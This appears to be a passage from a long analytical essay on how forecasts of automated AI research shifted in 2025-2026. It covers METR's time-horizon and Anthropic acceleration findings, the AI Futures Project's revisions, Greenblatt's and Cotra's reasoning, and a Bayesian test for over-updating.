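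In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap is very large and growing. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI agents doing internal research tasks. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for broken tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks.

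He then compared these lengths with estimates based on benchmark scores. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon doubles for about every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model's horizon can be estimated from its index score. That estimate was 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100.

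A 33-fold gap equals about five doublings. If the Automated Coder needs to handle a year of OpenAI's real work, and the gap stays the same, the date in the earlier calculation moves from May 2029 to early 2031. That delay is large, but less than two years.

Forecasters may also have allowed for part of the gap. METR times programmers who are generally skilled but may be new to the particular problem, and Naam notes that an expert could be as much as ten times faster. That would reduce the unexplained gap to a factor of three or four. A forecaster who requires a one-year horizon on METR's tasks may have chosen one that long because those tasks are tidier than real jobs. Adding 20 months to that person's forecast would count the difference twice.

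Naam's claim about growth weakens the case for early dates more, since a longer doubling time delays every later step. He found that between June and October 2026, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. OpenAI's data look different at lower success rates. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked the agents month by month, and Infobae reports these success rates.

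| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete in about a quarter of attempts had therefore at least roughly doubled in seven months. That is hard to explain if progress had generally stalled, but progress towards high reliability could still be slow.

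OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers gave to agents. Progress could look faster if researchers learned what agents are good at and gave them more suitable tasks, or slower if they came to trust agents with messier ones. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but it can only use tasks that a computer can mark.

The agents' success also varied by type of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch runs, and 25% of those to write code for running finished models. A company can't do without its programmers while the AI fails at an essential task, so when the Automated Coder arrives may depend more on the weakest of these skills than on the average.

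Progress also differs between benchmarks. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, which it built from a test called WeirdML V2. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may have stayed steady because developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If models still need skills that developers haven't trained for to reach the Automated Coder milestone, its date should depend on the slower trend.

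METR has also tried to measure research results directly. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…*, METR used a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 to speed up an already highly optimised version.

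GPT-5 made no real progress, although METR had judged its time horizon to be on trend. GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimated that people spend around $2,500 on each 1% gain, so they would have gained about 4% on the same budget. That estimate is very uncertain, the contest is one narrow problem, and newer models may do much better. But the experiment tests something close to what the milestone requires, so a large gain from the next model would be better evidence about the date than another on-trend horizon.

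### Greenblatt's test for Anthropic

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt interpreted the staff's claim of a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it. If he came to believe that, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

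That change of 2.7 years is about five times the effect of cutting the required horizon from three years to one. Greenblatt explained that almost all of it would come from learning that existing models were closer to the milestone than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

He thought the fourfold claim very unlikely and guessed that the true figure was about 1.55. To convert a productivity gain into faster AI progress, he used a simple model in which the pace of research is proportional to the speed of labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by experimental compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, a fourfold speed-up in labour makes research about 2.15 times as fast. He attributed two thirds of AI progress to research and one third to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

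| Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.2 |
| 4 (the staff's figure, taken literally) | 1.75 |
| 5.3 | 2 |

The exponents are partly guesswork. Greenblatt thought values from 0.3 to 0.7 were somewhat plausible for labour. Over that range, a fourfold speed-up in labour makes progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Even so, he was very sceptical of Anthropic's estimate for a doubled pace, which implies a roughly fortyfold productivity gain.

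Other forecasters could use the same test. Greenblatt guessed that some people at Anthropic would forecast later dates if the real gain was much smaller than they believed, and that sceptics would forecast earlier ones after a credible measurement of a large gain. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about its survey, not even the question, so outsiders could not tell whether his condition had been met. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in a METR note that, under standard economic assumptions, the amount of code Anthropic's engineers were merging implied a gain of more than twofold from coding agents alone. That was above Greenblatt's guess but well below fourfold.

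METR's November assessment of Anthropic came closer to an answer, though it measured the pace of progress rather than productivity. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi. METR estimated that the pace had about doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs.

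If AI caused between half and all of a doubling, Greenblatt's formula implies that AI was speeding up labour by a factor of 2.8 to 5.3, which includes the fourfold gain that would have sharply changed his forecast. At the bottom of METR's range, if AI caused half of the acceleration, the formula gives a factor of about 1.45, close to his guess in April.

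## How published forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

After METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, several forecasters moved their dates earlier by years. Some of them had moved the same dates later in 2025. Whether they overreacted depends on whether they were responding to new results each time or had only changed their method for turning old results into dates. The AI Futures Project explains its revisions in enough detail for readers to roughly distinguish the two.

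### Five forecasts from one group

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The forecasts change milestones twice, which obscures some of the movement. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 to 2035 during 2025. The apparent slip is only about a year because the milestone changes from AGI to the Automated Coder, which is easier to reach. The Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would rather rely on than the best human researchers without AI, is harder to reach than the Automated Coder. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for it was around the end of 2028, and Lifland's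 was about 2030.

Very little of the four-year delay in Lifland's AGI forecast during 2025 came from that year's new AI models. In April, two versions of his group's forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for an AI that programs better than people. Lifland chose 2030 because the forecasting model might be wrong or leave something out, and he put AGI a year later, in 2031. In July he moved AGI to 2033, partly because the group had corrected its model and partly because of new evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from a replacement, the AI Futures Model, so at least two of the four years came only from changes to the forecasting model.

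Neither side of the dispute over expected gains says much about remodelling, in which a forecaster learns nothing new about AI and only works out what her old information implied. She can still use conservation of expected evidence as a check. If she can guess that the new method will produce later dates, she should already have moved her forecast some way towards them.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both brought their Automated Coder medians forward by more than a year. AI Futures Project lists four main reasons:

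- METR had revised its tasks, which changed its time horizons for older models.
- METR had evaluated new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both forecasters had thought that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now thought 4 months and Lifland 4.5.
- Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought the Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

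The doubling formula roughly estimates how much the last two changes affected Kokotajlo's forecast. Starting from a time horizon of 3 hours at 80% success, the faster doubling time brings the Automated Coder about 16 months closer, and the lower requirement brings it another six months closer. His full model is more complicated, and his forecast moved by only about 18 months in all.

Much of the change in doubling time may have come from METR's new tasks. When METR switched to them, its own estimate of the recent doubling time fell by 18%, from 109 days to 89. The same cut would take the Project's estimate from 5.5 months to 4.5, which is Lifland's new estimate. The new models also moved the forecast, although they only continued the fast trend that began in 2024. The Project's 5.5 months had been slower than that trend because the forecasters had allowed for a return to slower growth.

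The Project also noted that Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some company researchers whom the forecasters respected were still predicting, in public and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the Project expected. The forecasters gave these predictions a little weight, but pointed out that many other researchers expected later dates.

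The group's forecasts also drew on a comparison of actual progress with its own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, with more data, they thought 75% was closer. The February figure came from averaging within categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions already gave 75% in February, and taking their median gave 84%, so the choice of method changed the estimate as much as the July update did.

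### August 2026

The August revision mostly changed the forecasting methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their dates had become only slightly earlier but that they were somewhat more confident in them. They had become unhappy with using time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. So they added two other methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another, their favourite, that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

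The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. An AI that gives no help has an uplift of one, so subtracting one leaves only the AI's contribution. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. The AI's contribution must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028.

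Kokotajlo's doubling time was partly guesswork. In Anthropic's staff surveys, average coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for that gave about three and a half months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt both sensed slower growth. With three and a half months, the same calculation gives November 2027. The three forecasters influence one another, so similar dates from them are not fully independent evidence.

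The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Its members still disagreed a great deal about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. The group also clarified that its forecasts assumed AI companies would go as fast as technically possible. Readers who had taken the earlier dates as unconditional would need to account for this assumption before comparing them with other forecasts.

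### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The November revision differed because it started from a surprising result. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers had examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Besides the scores and compute figures described earlier, they could see staff numbers, records of who had contributed what, the volume of code and the company's spending on AI agents. They interviewed about 15 key staff, though Anthropic ruled out particularly sensitive topics.

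Anthropic forecast a future model's metrics, and METR also saw the forecasts. Readers could eventually check whether insiders correctly predicted the next gain, but only if someone publishes the forecasts alongside the results.

METR did not expect to find much acceleration. In its report, which uncutnews.ch reproduces in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains that a marked speed-up would be surprising because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

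The main published evidence is the AECI. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. They repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and different sets of benchmarks and models, and nearly always found that the rate of progress had roughly doubled. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

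METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the reasons METR could publish. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought these could not explain why it had lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. This timing suggests that AI contributed, but many other things happened at Anthropic that autumn.

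Readers can't examine the rest of the argument. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could only disclose that evidence had been removed and which findings depended on it. Even the complete evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Mother Jones also reports that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw.

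Toby Ord raised the strongest objection to the published part. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Ord argues that, after allowing for this, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. With METR's 80% share, AI itself would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3, which is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. That is a fair answer, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

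Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier models. METR thought Anthropic might have been catching up after unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025, or that its models might be less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

About two weeks later, OpenAI published figures consistent with a more modest change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the ECI had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about 1.17 times Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024.

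OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents does as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. Greenblatt's formula converts that to progress about 1.2 times as fast, close to the measured 1.17. The match could be a coincidence, since the two growth rates come from different versions of the index. But the match gives forecasters some reason to doubt that what METR found at Anthropic was happening across the industry.

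### What each reader had expected

People who read METR's report in the same week reacted differently, mostly because they had expected very different things.

| Who | What they expected | How they reacted |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | At most a 4% chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up by November, in Kokotajlo's version of the model | All authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |
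| Greenblatt | A speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026 | Said he had been seriously wrong, and moved strongly towards superintelligence within one to two years |
| Mowshowitz | Rapid acceleration, as the companies had been saying | Minor changes |
| McCandlish, of Anthropic | Continued acceleration | Said many of METR's conclusions matched his own |

The Project had the most to explain, because it had published a detailed model less than three months earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interpreted METR's findings as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times (1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9). This put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the Project had judged overall progress to be only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Under the 1/p limit, a result with a 4% chance can multiply another probability by up to 25, so the limit hardly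 restricted how far the Project could move its forecast.

They estimated the new date in several ways.

| Method | Arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in extra productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
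| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid 2028 |

The first method comes closest to applying Bayes' rule directly. The AI Futures Model simulates many futures, and in Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of them had AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The method keeps only the futures that match METR's estimate and uses them to date the milestone. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May made the dates later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining futures.

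This method's weakness is that it assumes the real world is one of the model's rare futures, when such an improbable result is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong. The forecasters did look for mistakes in its parameters and structure, but reached no firm conclusion. The other four methods don't depend on the full model, but several rely on figures from Anthropic, so they are not independent confirmations. The forecasters also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made errors.

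Still, new results mattered most at this step. The forecasters named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their forecasts, and much of the remodelling was an attempt to account for it.

Lifland's median moved by about three years and Kokotajlo's by about one, although they had read the same report. Lifland had given far more weight to slow progress, so he had more probability to shift away from it.

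Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, thought that people making big changes to their forecasts were right to do so but must have made a mistake earlier. He had already taken the companies at their word. He also noted that public estimates had been climbing for weeks. In September, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Its card for a newer Haiku model gave about 1.7, so a further rise to 1.9 was not very surprising.

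But the Project's forecast was about how much AI was speeding up progress, and Anthropic's formal statements on that question had been much less alarming. In April, Anthropic had attributed the bend in its scores to human research. In August, it said publicly that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. Greenblatt recommended trusting the company's careful documents more than its executives' remarks, and an outsider who did so would have had good reason to expect a modest effect.

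Anthropic's private documents were less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the August report put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold.

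The finding was news to most outsiders in November, but McCandlish had little reason to be surprised. Anthropic already had nearly the same number in August and, by his account in ETV Bharat, had invited METR in because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

A hypothetical example shows how much of this people's initial beliefs can explain. Suppose four people are judging whether AI is already greatly speeding up AI progress, and all agree that METR's report would be eight times as likely if this were true as if it were false.

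| Probability before the report | Probability afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 25% | 21 points |
| 30% | 77% | 47 points |
| 80% | 97% | 17 points |
| 95% | 99% | 4 points |

Someone who had taken the claim seriously without believing it should change their forecast the most. Someone who started at 4% should still doubt the claim afterwards, because moving to 50% would require a likelihood ratio of 24, which is high for a report with most of its evidence missing. The Project did move that far, but the 4% came from one forecaster's model, and the Project had always allowed for the model being wrong. It also had other evidence by then, including McCandlish's statement and Anthropic's warning to investors.

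Mowshowitz's explanation is incomplete, because some of the people who moved their forecasts ended up with earlier dates than his. In a later post, he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50% and worried that some people were going too far too fast. If the Project had only been catching up with him, it should have stopped at his dates. The remaining gap comes from how the two sides convert the same acceleration into a date.

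### Why some forecasters thought it was such big news

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra called her METR colleagues' report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She had not worked on the report or seen its redacted parts. Like Greenblatt, she reasoned that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than it speeds up overall progress. Training compute was not growing any faster, so researchers would have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

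If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, and that compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up four to nine times to make progress two to three times as fast. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimated that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though she thought the true figure could be much higher or lower.

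According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and people may badly overestimate their own productivity. But if staff overestimated it by the same factor both times, the productivity gain from AI still doubled.

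Tom Davidson built the forecasting model that treats the yearly chance of AGI as unknown. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved his forecast for the full automation of AI research much earlier, because AI was both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He became only moderately more confident that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which progress after full automation keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

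He separated the feedback loop into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The report made the first stage look much stronger to him. For the second stage, the doubled pace ruled out the view that a compute shortage would immediately cancel the extra labour, but the shortage might still take effect later. The third stage looked only slightly stronger. The report could therefore change a forecast of one milestone a lot while changing a forecast of what happens afterwards only moderately.

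### A test for changing one's mind too much

Forecasters who move their predicted dates later one year and earlier the next may be following the evidence, or they may be giving too much weight to whatever they saw last. A test in Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) can help distinguish the two, even on questions that are still unresolved. If p is the probability a forecaster gives an event, her uncertainty is p × (1 − p). Over any period, the sum of the squared changes in a consistent forecaster's p should, on average, equal the fall in her uncertainty.

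The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability goes from p to q, then:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. Conservation of expected evidence requires q to equal p on average, so the right side averages zero. The same is true at every later step, so total movement must equal the total fall in uncertainty on average.

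Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities that a milestone will arrive by the end of 2028. The numbers are invented.

| Date | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 40% | – | 0.2400 |
| July 2025 | 25% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| December 2025 | 15% | 0.0100 | 0.1275 |
| April 2026 | 30% | 0.0225 | 0.2100 |
| November 2026 | 60% | 0.0900 | 0.2400 |

Her movement over nearly two years adds up to 0.145, but she is as uncertain at 60% as she was at 40%.

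This mismatch alone doesn't prove that she updated badly, because movement and uncertainty reduction need to match only on average over all the ways events could have gone. By December 2025 she had moved by only 0.0325 while her uncertainty had fallen by 0.1125, so a test then might have suggested that she updated too little. She had become fairly sure that the milestone wouldn't arrive by 2028, and in most of the futures she considered likely, she would have become even surer. Instead, something she thought improbable happened.

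The total isn't remarkable either, because a sound forecast that starts at 40% should move by 0.24 on average before the answer is known, and hers has moved by less.

Greenblatt's published forecasts are a shorter real series. His probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 fell from about 25% to 15% in August 2025, then rose to a little under 30% in April 2026. The movement was about 0.03 and his uncertainty rose by about 0.02, so movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by about 0.05, a difference that one ordinary surprise could easily produce.

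Many such series would be much stronger evidence, because good and bad luck should roughly cancel out. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their standard test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, and reaching that would take about 21 series like the invented example. If the excess were large across 21 unrelated questions, chance would be a poor explanation.

Twenty-one AI forecasters would not be enough, because they read the same METR reports, try the same models and sometimes defer to one another, so their errors would not cancel. Their forecasts on many different questions would be more useful. Augenblick and Rabin found that people who revised their forecasts a lot on one geopolitical event tended to do the same on others, so an AI forecaster's record on elections or wars might reveal a habit of making large revisions that two years of AI news can't.

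Large measurement errors also make forecasts look jumpy. If someone moves from 40% to 25% because she adopts a stricter definition of the milestone, she adds 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to her movement without changing her mind about AI. The Project changed both its milestones and its methods during this period, so anyone testing its record would first have to pick one milestone and calculate its probability for the same date from each published distribution.

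### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

In spring 2026 one forecaster charted how individuals' AGI forecasts had changed since 2023. He included only people who had published at least two forecasts with dates and some measure of uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024 most of them moved their forecasts earlier. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier, including the forecaster who made the chart.

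He matched these periods to the companies he thought had defined them. Forecast dates moved earlier in ChatGPT's years, later in the year of xAI, Meta and Gemini, and earlier again in Anthropic's period. If he is right, forecasters may be judging decades of progress by the last few models they tried. Forecasters who do that will usually have to reverse part of each change later, and the chart shows such a reversal.

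The movement in these forecasts has more innocent explanations. Forecasters who had thought very fast progress possible in 2025 didn't see it, and then the results of early 2026 exceeded what many of them expected. Anyone reasoning well from that evidence would have moved their forecasts later and then earlier. Some of the shift to later dates in 2025 may also have come from medians moving later as time passed without the milestone, which doesn't depend on any reaction to AI models. Most of Lifland's shift to later dates came from changes to his forecasting method.

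The chart makes the shared pattern look neater than it was. Its author grouped forecasts into four periods, accepted somewhat different definitions of AGI and guessed many of the uncertainty ranges. He also counted only people who revised their forecasts, so someone who looked at the new models in early 2026, decided that nothing had changed and published nothing would not appear in that year's data.

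He acknowledged that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move, but then mistakenly took everyone else's recent changes as a reason to change his own forecast. Other people's forecasts can be evidence if they know something he doesn't. But the direction of their recent changes isn't a further reason to move the same way, and if they had all overreacted to the same models, it would be a reason to move the other way.

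Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A single on-trend time horizon is weak evidence because the measurements are so noisy. If AI forecasters share this tendency, they probably overreact to each new score. They may also have underreacted to METR's report, if its hidden evidence is as strong as METR believes.

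Forecasters could show how much of a shift comes from new results by running those results through their old method before changing it. If the date moves by six months under the old method and by another two years under the new one, the new results account for only the first six months. The AI Futures Project did part of this in November, when it kept its existing model and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate.
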